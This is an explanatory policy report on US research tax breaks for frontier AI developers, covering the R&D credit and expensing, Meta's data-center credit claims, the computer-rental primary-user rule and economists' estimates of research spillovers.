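# Should Frontier AI Development Receive General R&amp;D Tax Subsidies?

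## The research tax breaks and the dispute over them

A research tax break lowers the tax bill of a company that spends money on research and development (R&D). Most rich countries have one. The United States has two large federal ones: a deduction that a company can take immediately, and a credit subtracted directly from the tax it owes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can use both on the same terms as a drug maker or a tractor factory. Meta uses both. Senator Ron Wyden has a draft bill that would take the credit away from frontier AI. Other options are to attach conditions to the support or direct it to different research. The best choice depends on an old argument about research in general and on how well that argument applies to AI.

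### Why subsidize research

The old argument for subsidizing research is that firms do too little of it because they consider what they will earn and ignore what other people will gain, and that a subsidy can correct this. By the same reasoning, research that hurts other people should be taxed.

Take an invented firm that can spend $100 this year on a better way to coat batteries. Next year the method would bring in $106. That 6% is the private return, what the firm itself earns on its research spending. Its investors want 8%, so it drops the project. But suppose other manufacturers would have learned from the method, by reading the patent or hiring away the engineers, and would have gained $9 without paying for it. The $9 is a knowledge spillover. It brings the social return, which is the gain to everyone together with the firm included, to 15%. Society has lost a good project that a $2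 subsidy would have rescued, since $106 on an outlay of $98 is a little more than 8%. (If $5 of the firm's $106 were profit that it took from a competitor, that $5 would count toward the private return but not the social one. Economists call it business stealing.)

If the coating process also pollutes a river, at a cost of $12 to the people downstream, the social return drops to 3%, leaving business stealing aside. This harm is a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the activity. The firm was right not to invest, though pollution was not its reason, and the $2 subsidy would have led to a loss. If the private return were 10%, the firm would go ahead without a subsidy, even though the social return would be only 7%. A tax equal to the $12 of harm, combined with a $9 subsidy for the spillover, would stop the project. Economists call such a tax a corrective or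 Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), the work of Congress's own policy analysts, gives spillovers as the main justification for the credit. The analysts allow that firms may also do too much research. Their one example is a race in which several firms chase the same discovery and together spend more than it is worth. They conclude from the economic literature that the spillovers outweigh this rivalry. But their comparison weighs only benefits to other firms against losses to other firms. It leaves out the harm the product itself might do to people, which is much of the argument about frontier AI.

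### The immediate deduction

Tax law normally makes a company spread the cost of something long-lived, such as an office building, over many years of deductions. From 1954, a company could instead deduct the whole cost of research in the year it paid, which tax lawyers call expensing. The tax law of 2017 made companies spread domestic research costs over five years, starting in 2022, but Congress reversed this in July 2025. Expensing applies again to tax years that begin after December 31, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*. The new rule, section 174A of the tax code, covers "any domestic research or experimental expenditures" of the year, as quoted in a law-firm article on Mondaq. Companies must still spread foreign research costs over 15 years.

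The value of expensing is easy to overrate because it changes only when a firm saves tax. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a $100 deduction saves $21 whether the firm takes it now or later. Under the five-year rule, a firm deducted $10 in the first year, $20 in each of the next four and $10 in the sixth. At an interest rate of 6.82%, which the Congressional Research Service uses in its work on the credit, those tax savings are worth about $17.90 today. Expensing is therefore worth roughly $3.10 more per $100 of research than the five-year rule.

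A letter from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates revenue for Congress, to Senator Elizabeth Warren shows the same thing on the scale of the federal budget. The 2025 law let companies quickly take the deductions still outstanding from 2022 to 2024, and Warren asked what would happen if they had to take them over five years instead. The committee estimated that revenue would be $67.1 billion higher in fiscal year 2026, lower in the years after it, and unchanged in total over ten years.

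### The research credit

The research credit dates from 1981. Congress let it lapse and revived it many times before making it permanent in 2015. Section 41 of the *Internal Revenue Code* lists the research expenses that qualify: the wages of people who do, supervise or directly support the research; supplies; payments for the use of someone else's computers; and 65% of what the firm pays outside contractors, with a higher share for some research consortia. Land and equipment that the firm depreciates do not count. An AI company can therefore count what it pays to rent chips from a cloud provider but not what it pays to buy them, though the 2025 law lets it deduct the purchase at once. Rent does not count to the extent that the company earns money by renting out substantially identical machines.

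The work must also pass four tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The costs must be experimental in the laboratory sense, and the firm must seek information that is technological in nature, aim for a new or improved product or process, and use a process of experimentation to achieve it. Routine market surveys don't qualify, and neither does copying an existing product or adapting one for a single customer.

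A general research subsidy is open to any firm that meets the requirements, and the tax authority doesn't ask what the product is for or whom it might hurt. In *Improving Tax Treatment of R&D Would Boost Productivity and Growth*, Akusti Leino of the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, criticizes the tax code for treating nearly all R&D alike. He writes that basic science does the most for society in the long run but gets about the same terms as refining a product. Congress does make some exceptions by subject. Research in the social sciences, arts and humanities earns no credit, and drug companies have a separate 25% credit for clinical testing of treatments for rare diseases.

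Companies can choose between two ways of calculating the credit, and most use the simplified one:

credit = 14% × (this year's qualifying expenses − half the average of the previous three years)

A firm that spent an average of $80 million a year on research over the last three years and spends $100 million this year subtracts half that average, $40 million, and gets a tax credit of 14% of the remaining $60 million, which is $8.4 million.

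The firm's gain from doing *more* research is smaller. If it spends one extra dollar, this year's credit rises by 14 cents. But the dollar also raises the three-year average by 33 cents in each of the next three years. The firm must subtract half of that average, so each year it subtracts about 17 cents more and loses 14% of that, or 2.3 cents, in credit. Over three years it loses 7 cents, which leaves a net gain of 7 cents.

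The credit's value falls further because a company may not take it and also deduct the full cost of the research behind it. The company must either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit that is smaller by the corporate tax rate. More than 90% of corporations took the smaller credit in 2014, the most recent year with data. At today's rate of 21%, a 7-cent credit shrinks to about 5.5 cents.

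The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate of the simplified credit at about 8%. This differs from the earlier figure mostly because of discounting, since the lost credit comes later and is worth a little less today. At a 6.82% discount rate, the three losses are worth 6.1 cents instead of 7, which leaves 7.9 cents before the 21% reduction and 6.2 cents after it. The reduction matters less than it seems to, because a dollar that the firm deducts costs it only 79 cents after tax, and 6.2 cents out of 79 is again 7.9%. Either figure is right as long as the credit and the cost are both measured before tax or both after tax.

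*Bad breaks*, a May 2025 Stanford policy brief by Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa, gives a higher range of 11.1% to 15.8%. These figures are the two statutory rates, 14% and 20%, after the 21% reduction, and they apply only to spending above the base. The 20% rate belongs to the older "regular" method, under which the base must be at least half of current spending. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this minimum binds 98% of corporations. For them, only half of each extra dollar earns the credit, so the effective rate is 10% before the reduction. The Service's average rate across both methods is 8.2%.

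All of this assumes the firm has tax to pay. The credit can offset only about three quarters of a corporation's income tax. The firm can carry any unused credit back one year or forward up to 20, but it can't get the credit as a cash refund. Small start-ups can set some of it against payroll tax. A large company that is losing money has to wait to use the credit, and each year's delay makes the 5.5 cents worth less.

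### Is expensing a subsidy at all?

Nobody disputes that the credit is a subsidy, but participants in the debate disagree about whether expensing is one. If it is, "taking away the subsidy" would mean ending expensing as well as the credit.

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, the tax analyst Adam Michel compares capital spending with wages, which an employer deducts in full in the year it pays them. Letting employers do the same for capital, he writes, "is not a subsidy; it is equal treatment." The arithmetic partly supports him. If a firm spends $100 on research and expenses it, the firm saves $21 of tax at the start, so the project costs $79. If the research brings in $110 a year later, the firm pays 21% tax on that and keeps $86.90. Its return on the $79 is 10%, the same as in a world with no corporate tax. The government has in effect put up 21% of the money and taken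 21% of the proceeds. If the firm has to spread the deduction over five years, the government puts up less but takes just as much, which is why Leino treats the slower schedule as a penalty on research.

In *The Case Against Expensing R&E* (2024), Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, applies ordinary income tax principles to research and experimentation (R&E) costs. He argues that a cost that produces income for years should be deducted over those years, which means 15 or 20 years for a patent and more than 70 for a copyright. By that standard, even the five-year schedule was a large subsidy, and expensing is a much larger one. Avi-Yonah would support research by making the credit refundable. Start-ups with no profits cannot use a deduction, he argues, while a large company can deduct the cost of a new phone model from which nobody else learns much.

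The main question is whether a researcher's salary is a running cost or the purchase of an asset. It is some of both, and the government's own accountants have not settled it. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* measures tax breaks against two baselines. One treats every research project as a success with a five-year life, so expensing counts as a tax break. The other treats expensing as normal because it is hard to tell which projects succeed and how long their results will last. The research credit is a tax break under both.

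The estimated value of the research deduction depends heavily on the baseline. Cowx and her co-authors count $69 billion in tax savings from the deduction in 2021, more than twice the $32 billion that corporations claimed in credits. But the $69 billion is 21% of everything companies deducted, which assumes that they would otherwise never deduct research at all. Compared with a five-year schedule, at the same 6.82% rate, the deductions saved companies only about $10 billion, and compared with Treasury's more lenient baseline they saved nothing.

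The Congressional Research Service avoids the question of labels by using the marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of the profit on a barely worthwhile research project that goes to tax. A negative rate means the government adds to the profit. The last column of the table applies each rate to investors who require a 6% return after tax.

| Tax treatment of the research | Marginal effective tax rate | Pretax return that leaves investors 6% |
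|---|---|---|
| No corporate tax benefits | 27.2% | 8.2% |
| With expensing | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Expensing and the credit | −30.3% | 4.6% |
| Expensing, the credit and deductible interest on debt | −47.2% | 4.1% |

The second row supports Michel. Expensing reduces the corporate tax on the project to zero, and the remaining 7.8% is what shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains. In the third row, the tax treatment becomes a subsidy by any definition, since a project that earns 4.6% now satisfies investors who want 6%. In a post from before the 2025 law, the Tax Policy Center found much the same, with a rate of zero under expensing alone and about −29% when the credit is added. It also says the two breaks are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

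The −47.2% figure may overstate the research subsidy because it includes the deduction for interest, which companies can take on borrowing for almost any purpose. The calculation assumes that about a third of the investment is funded by debt, the corporate average. For a developer that raises its money by selling shares, the figure is −30.3%.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, because Michel's argument applies to the deduction but not to the credit, which has to be justified by spillovers. To deny frontier developers the credit, Congress would need only to believe that the spillover argument fails for them or that harms cancel out the benefits. Denying them expensing as well would need a stronger reason. Most equipment and software can now be deducted immediately too, so AI research would be treated worse than the machines it runs on.

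### What the breaks cost, and the four options

The Congressional Research Service cites congressional estimates that, across all industries, the credit will cost the government $188.9 billion and expensing $104.1 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. The sum, $293 billion, is a rough measure of the combined cost because each estimate assumes that the rest of the tax code stays the same. The Treasury Department declines to publish such totals for that reason. It also warns that cash estimates for a new deferral can overstate the real cost, since the government collects the deferred tax later. The expensing figure is probably somewhat overstated for this reason.

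Congress has four broad options for the frontier developers' share. It can keep the present rules, on the view that AI research spills over like other research or that tax officials are poorly equipped to tell good research from bad. It can exclude frontier AI from the credit, expensing or both. Excluding it from the credit alone would cost a developer using the simplified method about 5.5 cents on each extra dollar of qualifying research, and would leave the research close to the neutral treatment that Michel describes. It can let developers keep the credit only if they meet certain conditions, such as letting outsiders test their models. Or it can redirect the money from capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, to safety research, which aims to make them reliable, controllable or hard to misuse. The rare-disease credit is a precedent for paying extra for one kind of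 research, though a clinical trial is much easier to recognize from a tax return than a safety experiment.

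## Working out what AI developers receive now

The value of these tax breaks to a frontier developer depends first on whether it has taxable profits. Meta has large profits, so it can use a research credit almost as soon as it claims it. A developer that is still losing money builds up credits that may go unused for years.

### Meta's research credit

On September 30, 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta tells the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that its AI data centers are an experiment that could fail. The reporters relied on four people with knowledge of Meta's operations and on the company's securities filings, according to *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026). Meta classifies the data centers as "pilot models" and claims the research credit on the chips it buys for them from Nvidia and other makers. It began doing this about two years before the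 story appeared.

The credit cut Meta's taxes by $0.7 billion in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. The Times found that no other publicly traded company gets as much from the credit. Meta reported $57 billion in research spending for 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Meta claims billions in tax credits via AI 'experiment' classification*, so the credit paid for about 7% of that. The table adds research spending for 2023 and 2024 from Meta's annual reports. Its last column estimates how much spending Meta must have claimed as qualifying.

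| Year | Research credit | Reported research spending | Credit as a share of that spending | Estimated qualifying expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.7 billion | $38 billion | 2% | $13 billion |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion | $44 billion | 5% | $24 billion |
| 2025 | $3.9 billion | $57 billion | 7% | $44 billion |

The estimate uses the formula for the simplified credit to work back from the credit to the qualifying expenses. The 14% rate, reduced by 21%, is about 11%, so each dollar of credit requires about $9 of qualifying expenses above the base. The estimate assumes that Meta uses the simplified method and that its qualifying expenses were flat until 2023.

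On these assumptions, Meta's qualifying expenses grew by $31 billion in two years, while its reported research spending grew by only $19 billion. Chip purchases would explain the difference. Companies record chips as capital investment, so claiming the credit on them raises qualifying expenses without raising reported research spending by the same amount. The difference could also arise because Meta started counting more of its engineers' wages, or because some of the credit belongs to earlier years. Meta's filings give one total for the credit and do not show how much of it comes from data centers.

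The 7% measures the size of the transfer, whereas the discount on Meta's next qualifying dollar is the 5.5 cents worked out earlier. A jump in spending raises the annual credit more at first than in later years. If Meta adds $10 billion of chips to its claim in one year, that year's credit rises by about $1.1 billion, but the base also rises, which reduces credits over the next three years by about half that amount in total. If Meta's qualifying expenses stayed at $44 billion, its credit would settle at about $2.4 billion a year.

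Meta's share of the credit's national cost depends on how that cost is measured. A group of Democratic senators wrote that Meta could account for "more than 10%" of all research credits by one measure, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The congressional estimate of $188.9 billion over five years, an average of $37.8 billion a year, gives about the same share. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group critical of corporate tax breaks, puts the share at about a sixth, apparently because it counts only the cost of credits to corporations.

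### Meta's other tax savings

Expensing is worth less to Meta than the credit. Compared with the five-year rule, expensing saves a company about $3.10 per $100 of research, or nearly $1.8 billion on Meta's $57 billion. The true figure is probably lower because Meta does some of its research abroad, where the 15-year schedule still applies. If expensing is neutral treatment, as Michel believes, none of this saving counts as support.

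ITEP calculates that a 21% tax on Meta's 2025 profits of $79 billion would have come to $16.5 billion. Meta reported a current federal tax expense of $2.8 billion, or 3.5% of its profits. The research credit accounts for $3.9 billion of the $13.7 billion difference. The rest should not be counted as research support, or even as a permanent saving, because 2025 was an unusual year.

The 2025 tax year was the first in which companies could take the catch-up deductions left over from 2022 to 2024. A firm that spent $100 million on research every year would have had $210 million left to deduct at the start of 2025. It could deduct all of that plus the year's own $100 million, for a total of $310 million. Its 2025 tax bill would look tiny, but it would have no leftover deductions for 2026.

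Large companies might have lost part of this benefit to the corporate alternative minimum tax, which is meant to collect at least 15% of the income that the largest companies report to shareholders. In February 2026, the IRS and the Treasury allowed companies to subtract the catch-up deductions from that income too, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026). Some of the minimum tax's original Democratic supporters had written to the Treasury to oppose such changes, arguing that the tax was meant to stop any billion-dollar company from paying less than 15%. A Treasury official said that the tax was aimed at aggressive tax planning and that Congress had deliberately chosen the rules for recovering costs.

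AI companies also get tax benefits that aren't tied to research. They can deduct the interest on money they borrow for data centers, which Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* criticizes as a subsidy for debt. Many states also exempt the computer equipment from sales tax, and a Senate investigation found this exemption to be worth more than the better-known property-tax breaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*.

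### Whether a data center can be an experiment

Meta declined to tell the Times what makes its data centers experimental, so outsiders have to infer its legal argument from the rules. Treasury regulations from 2014 define a pilot model as a model of a product that a company makes to resolve uncertainty about the product while developing or improving it. The model can be full-size and fully working, and the company can later sell it or put it to use. An aircraft maker that builds a prototype to find out whether a new wing works may count the cost of the prototype's aluminum as a research expense, even if it later sells the plane to an airline.

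The uncertainty must be technical, meaning that the company lacks the information to know whether it can make the product, how to make it, or which design is right. Doubt about whether customers will pay doesn't count, so a data center that might fail because demand for AI is too low is not an experiment in this sense.

The credit also requires that at least 80% of the research activities belong to a process of experimentation, in which the company compares alternatives by modeling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The company must do the work before the product is ready for commercial use. If the whole product fails these tests, the company can apply them again to a part of it, such as the cooling system.

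Even if the pilot model is genuine, the chips are a problem because the credit excludes depreciable property, which would ordinarily include a server chip that works for several years. Meta presumably argues that the chips are materials in the model, like the aluminum in the prototype, and not equipment it bought to do research with. But Congress wrote the exclusion into the credit itself, while the Treasury wrote the pilot-model rule for the research deduction. It is doubtful that the Treasury's rule can override the exclusion for a building full of machines that Meta goes on using in its business.

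Two court decisions suggest other arguments the IRS could make. In *Union Carbide v. Commissioner* (2012), a chemical company had tested improvements to its processes during normal production runs and claimed the raw materials as research supplies. A federal appeals court refused the credit because the company would have bought the materials anyway to make the products it sold. The same reasoning applies to Meta if it would have bought the same chips anyway to train and run its AI models. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder claimed the cost of building new kinds of vessels. It lost because it could not show that at least 80% of the work was experimentation, and the court did not accept the novelty of the ships as a substitute.

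Tax specialists have raised similar doubts. Several said the credit is for projects with a high technical risk of failure, according to *Meta gặp rắc rối với khoản miễn giảm thuế*, a VietnamPlus summary of news coverage. They gave Google's work on miniature data centers carried by satellites as an example of a project that would fit, and they found it unusual to treat AI data centers spread over thousands of hectares as a trial. The chips are commercial products that already work. One of the Times's sources said some people in Meta's finance department wondered whether the approach would survive an IRS review.

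In Meta's defense, its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company had invested $200 billion in research and development over five years and uses incentives that Congress created to encourage such investment. That may be a fair description of the policy, but it doesn't affect whether a particular chip is a research supply. Stone also said that data centers optimized for AI need extensive testing that nobody can simulate, which helps Meta's case more.

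This could well be true of a new design, since a full-size trial may be the only way for engineers to find out how a very large number of chips will behave together. The claim is much weaker for a later data center that copies the design. If the uncertainty is in the network or the cooling, the rules suggest a credit for developing those parts. Most of the money at stake for Meta is presumably in the chips, which make up about 39% of the spending on a one-gigawatt data center, according to the Senate investigation's estimate.

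Meta's auditor, the accounting firm EY, approved the approach and has since offered it to other companies, according to the Times. EY's approval is some evidence that the claim is defensible, but EY is hardly a neutral judge because it sells the idea to other clients.

### What Meta has set aside

Meta's reserve for tax positions that the IRS might reject grew by 45% over two years, from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion, and Meta lists its research credits first among the reasons for uncertainty. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion a year in research credits, and the Times found that none of them had flagged the credit as a risk. Lisa De Simone, a former tax adviser at EY, stressed that the warning to investors comes from Meta's own accountants.

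The reserve is a poor guide to how much of the credit Meta could lose. It covers all of Meta's disputed tax positions and is almost three times the $6.6 billion in research credits that Meta reported for 2023 to 2025. The reserve grew by $5.8 billion, close to the $5.9 billion in credits for 2024 and 2025. This suggests a link, but Meta does not break the reserve down in enough detail to confirm one. Accounting rules require a reserve whenever a company cannot be confident of keeping the whole benefit, so having one does not mean that the company expects to lose.

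An older dispute suggests that the IRS may take years to settle this one. Meta claimed more than $4 billion in compensation for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a research expense because he had invented features for Facebook. That dispute is still unresolved, according to ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*. The credit was $355 million and dates from about a decade ago, VietnamPlus reports. If the data-center claim takes as long, Meta will have had the use of the money for years, even if it eventually has to repay it with interest.

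### The letters from Congress

More than two dozen House Democrats wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on October 7, 2026, asking the administration to stop Meta and other technology companies from using what the lawmakers called an "overly expansive interpretation of qualifying expenditures." They were concerned that the credit would subsidize ordinary construction that the companies would have done anyway.

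On October 13, seven Democratic members of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to Zuckerberg. Senator Wyden led the group. In August, he had proposed denying tax incentives for building data centers (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). The senators called the research credit a generally useful and necessary tool but argued that Meta's use of it violates "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of the law. They also warned that Meta's use of the credit could lead to further investigation, according to Kim (2026) in the legal news service Law360.

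The senators wrote that it remained unclear how Meta had produced $6.6 billion in credits, but that, based on published reports, a substantial share appeared likely to be for data centers. They asked Meta for its legal justification and for the amounts it had claimed for chips, other computer equipment and the supplies that run the data centers. Those amounts would show how much of the credits came from data centers, which is unclear from Meta's filings.

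The coverage of the senators' letter includes Stone's two-part defense, which gives none of the numbers the senators asked for, but no reply from the Treasury or the IRS. The IRS could not say much about Meta in any case, because federal law makes tax returns confidential. The Treasury, however, could publish guidance on when, if ever, a working data center counts as a pilot model, without naming any company.

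### A developer without taxable profits

A developer with the same research program as Meta but no taxable profit could claim the same credit, but it could only carry the credit forward because it would have no income tax to reduce. The payroll-tax exception that the Compute Law Blog notes is for small start-ups. A firm must have gross receipts of less than $5 million to qualify, and it can use no more than $500,000 of credit a year against payroll tax. A frontier developer with paying customers will have passed the first limit long ago, and $500,000 would be a very small part of its budget.

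A credit loses value the longer a firm waits to use it. At the 6.82% discount rate used earlier, a credit of 5.5 cents is worth 4 cents today if the firm uses it in five years and 2.8 cents if it uses it in ten. Investors in a risky company expect a much higher return. At 15% a year, the same credit is worth 2.7 cents today if used in five years and 1.4 cents if used in ten. If the company fails before it makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing.

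Expensing can matter more than the credit to such a company, at least compared with the five-year rule it replaced. For example, a developer with $100 million of revenue, $120 million of domestic research costs and $30 million of other costs has lost $50 million. Under the old rule, it could deduct only $12 million of the research costs in the first year, which left it with a taxable profit of $58 million and a tax bill of about $12 million. Expensing removes that bill and lets the developer report the $50 million loss, which it can carry forward and set against up to 80% of its taxable income in a later year.

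The same change makes the credit less useful. Under the five-year rule, the developer could have used its research credit to pay most of the $12 million in tax. With expensing it owes no tax, so it has to carry the credit forward to a later year. Once a developer is losing money for tax purposes as well, it also has to carry extra deductions forward, so it matters much less whether the law grants them now or over five years.

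A general research subsidy therefore gives the most immediate help to the developers that need it least. Avi-Yonah's refundable credit would correct this, but it would also be a large new payment to frontier AI companies, whose work is itself in dispute.

### The primary-user rule

Many developers rent their computers, and the rent can qualify for the research credit. But a 1989 Treasury regulation can disqualify the rent if the computers are reserved for one developer's research.

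When Congress created the credit in 1981, it covered rent on any equipment used for research. In 1986, Congress narrowed this to computers. Its tax staff explained at the time that computers were expensive and that the remaining allowance would help small businesses that couldn't afford to buy or lease one. Congress left the details to the Treasury, whose regulation requires that someone other than the taxpayer own and operate the computer, that it be off the taxpayer's premises, and that the taxpayer not be its "primary user."

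*R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, a Tax Adviser article by specialists at the accounting firm KPMG, traces this history and argues that the rules no longer fit. The drafters had time-sharing in mind, in which many customers used terminals connected to one large central machine. The Treasury has not revised the regulation since. The rules for the credit define neither "computer" nor "primary". The IRS guide for auditors of the credit, updated in June 2025, only repeats the statute's words on computer rental.

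These gaps matter for anyone who rents from a cloud provider. The KPMG specialists suggest that "primary user" could reasonably mean someone who uses a computer more than half the time. A customer who rents capacity on demand may not know which servers did the work or who else was using them, and would have to ask the provider. The answer also depends on what counts as the computer, since a developer may be the only user of a rack of chips for a month but a minor user of the data center that houses it.

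Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 billion on rented computing for research. The $1 billion can count toward the credit if the developer shares the machines with many other customers. If it reserves the same number of chips for itself, it may be their primary user, and then none of the rent counts. At 5.5 cents on the dollar, the credit differs by about $55 million for the same research.

Even more oddly, if Meta's position holds, a company that buys its chips can get the credit by calling the data center a pilot model, while a company that rents a whole data center for its research can't get it.

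### OpenAI's request

In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the R&D credit rule. A week later, the law professor Andrew Leahey supported the request in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). Even a company that owes no tax now has reason to make such a request, because it can use the credits it earns now against taxes it owes over the next 20 years.

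According to Leahey, the Treasury wanted to stop companies from putting their own computers in someone else's building, signing some paperwork and claiming the credit for "renting" them. If one customer uses a machine most of the time, the Treasury has some reason to suspect that the customer is really the owner. But Leahey argues that AI developers have ordinary reasons to reserve capacity, because training may need dedicated machines for security and performance. In those cases, the rule penalizes customers who are buying a genuine service from another company.

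Leahey says research policy "doesn't need to become an AI subsidy machine." He would ask who owns the equipment in substance, and he proposes a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a company can assume it is complying with the law. The provider would have to own, operate and maintain the equipment, keep it off the customer's premises and bear the normal risks of ownership. The IRS could still refuse the credit if the customer bore the risk that the hardware would lose value, or was passing its own equipment through a provider that existed mainly on paper. If the provider sold similar capacity to unrelated customers, that would help the customer's case but would not be decisive.

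Leahey's version of the rule, which tests who bears the loss in value, could still deny the credit for the longest and largest contracts. Chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. A developer that rents them for three months leaves that risk with the provider, but one that commits to paying for them over most of their useful lives takes on much of it, whatever the contract calls the payments. The Treasury would have to decide how long a commitment can be and still qualify.

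The history of the rule also supports both sides. The KPMG specialists point out that the statute sets no condition on who owns the computer or where it is located, and conclude that Congress wanted a flexible rule. But the original explanation was about small businesses that couldn't afford their own computer, which doesn't describe a developer that can reserve an entire data center. Leahey's warning that the regulations may exclude a whole class of technology research is overstated, since AI developers can still claim their researchers' wages and the rent on computers they share.

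His argument for consistent treatment is nonetheless convincing. If rented computing deserves a credit, it is hard to see why the same computing should lose it when one customer reserves the machines. But this does not establish that frontier AI research deserves the credit, and changing the rule would raise the cost of the subsidy before Congress had decided whether it does.

### What public accounts leave out

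Meta's filings combine credits for all of its research. The company also develops advertising systems and headsets, so the $3.9 billion would not measure support for frontier AI even if the data-center share were known. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion in credits, also without showing how much relates to AI models. They may not mention the risk because they make no claim like Meta's, make a smaller one, or are more confident about it.

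Privately held companies disclose even less, because they have no general duty to publish their accounts. Outsiders can't see how many credits such a company has built up, when it expects to use them, or how it treats its reserved computing under the primary-user rule. They also can't calculate the rule's effect from the size of a developer's computing contracts, because the developer uses some of that capacity to serve customers rather than to do research.

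The tax returns would answer many of these questions. Federal law requires the IRS to give returns to the chairmen of the congressional tax committees on request, but Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is in the minority and has to ask Meta for the information.

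## Estimating the social return to research

The case for the research credit depends on how far the social return to research exceeds the private return. Both are hard to observe, because a company's accounts show its earnings but not which research produced them, and nobody records what other people gained. Economists have tried to overcome this problem in two main ways, by comparing firms with each other and by comparing the growth of the whole economy with its spending on research.

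### Telling spillovers from business stealing

Research by other companies can help a firm by giving it something to learn from (a knowledge spillover) or hurt it by drawing away its customers (business stealing). A study that lumps all outside research together could find no effect even if both forces were strong.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two forces by measuring how close each pair of firms is in technology and how close it is in products. Closeness in technology compares the firms' patents, which the US patent office sorts into classes:

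closeness = Σ(a × b) ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

In this formula, a and b are the shares of each firm's patents that fall in a given class, and Σ is the sum over all classes. Suppose a battery maker has 60% of its patents in battery chemistry and 40% in coatings, while a hearing-aid maker has 80% in battery chemistry and 20% in audio. They overlap only in battery chemistry, so the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The bottom is √(0.52 × 0.68), or about 0.59. Their closeness is therefore 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

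The measure of closeness in products applies the same formula to firms' shares of sales across narrowly defined industries. The battery maker and the hearing-aid maker sell to different customers, so their closeness in products is 0. A company that makes fuel cells for cars might sell to the same customers as the battery maker but hold quite different patents.

The economists then calculated two pools of outside research for each firm. If the hearing-aid maker has accumulated $100 million of research, it adds $81 million to the battery maker's technology pool and nothing to its rival pool. Learning should appear as a benefit from the technology pool, and business stealing as a loss from the rival pool. The method works only if the two pools don't rise and fall together. In a later and larger sample, their correlation was 0.43, so much of their movement was separate.

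That sample comes from *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), which extended the original data to 2015. It covers 1,985 firms listed on US stock markets, compared with 705 in the original. Each firm had at least four years of data and had applied for a patent between 1970 and 2006. The sample excludes firms whose sales and staff jumped from one year to the next, because a merger was the likely cause. Most of the remaining firms were manufacturers.

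They estimated how a firm's sales varied with its two pools, holding constant its workforce, physical capital and own accumulated research. They also controlled for permanent differences between firms and for anything that affected all firms in the same year. A 1% larger technology pool was associated with about 0.23% more sales from the same inputs. A 1% larger rival pool had no clear effect on productivity but lowered a firm's market value by about 0.09%. This fits the theory, in which firms learn from their technological neighbors and lose business to their competitors.

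### Using tax changes to check the cause

These patterns could come from a shared rise in demand. If demand for batteries takes off, every company that knows battery chemistry will sell more and do more research, so the firms will appear to be learning from each other even if they aren't.

Lucking and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in how research is taxed. States introduced and changed their own research credits at different times, and the federal credit is worth different amounts to different firms because it depends on their past spending. The inventors' addresses on a company's patents show roughly where its laboratories are, so the economists could estimate what research costs the company after tax. They then isolated the part of outside research that moved with taxes. If the hearing-aid maker does more research because its state introduced a research credit, and the battery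 maker in another state then becomes more productive, a battery boom is a less likely explanation.

Using only tax-driven research raised the estimated effect of the technology pool on productivity from 0.24 to 0.29, but lowered its estimated effect on market value from 0.32 to 0.10. The drop suggests that part of the original market-value result came from shared booms. The check would be invalid if states tended to introduce credits when their local technology firms were about to do well anyway.

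### From the regressions to 58% and 14%

The economists converted these percentages into returns by multiplying them by the ratio of annual sales to accumulated research, which is 2.345 for the median firm. The table shows each part of their calculation.

| Effect of an extra $1 of research | Calculation | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm produces more | 2.345 × 0.015 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
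| The firm takes output from rivals | 2.345 × 0.5 × 0.086 | 10.1% | none |
| Other firms learn and produce more | 2.345 × 0.231 | none | 54.2% |
| Total | | 13.6% | 57.7% |

By this estimate, about three quarters of what a firm earns on its research comes at the expense of its rivals. Society still gains much more than the firm does, because other firms learn so much from its research. In the original study, Bloom and colleagues estimated a similar social return of 55% and a higher private return of about 21%.

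The private return is the less well supported of the two figures. The 0.5 in the second row is an assumption that half of what rivals lose in market value is lost output and half is lower prices. If the lost-output share were zero, the private return would be 3.5%, and if it were one, about 24%. The social return would be 57.7% whatever the share. So the ratio of social to private return, about four here, could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 16 on the same evidence.

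The estimate of the social return comes from the ordinary regression rather than the one that uses only tax changes. This choice did not inflate the result, since putting the tax-based numbers into the same formula raises the social return to about 70% and leaves the private return at 13%. But the formula assumes that all firms are the same size, do the same amount of research and have the same links to each other. And because it measures output by sales, it may count as spillovers some knowledge that firms paid for through licenses.

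Both returns are also gross, meaning they make no deduction for knowledge going out of date. The deduction would be larger for the firm, whose idea stops earning much once rivals have copied it, than for society, which can go on using the idea. Including it would lower both returns and probably raise the ratio of the social return to the private one.

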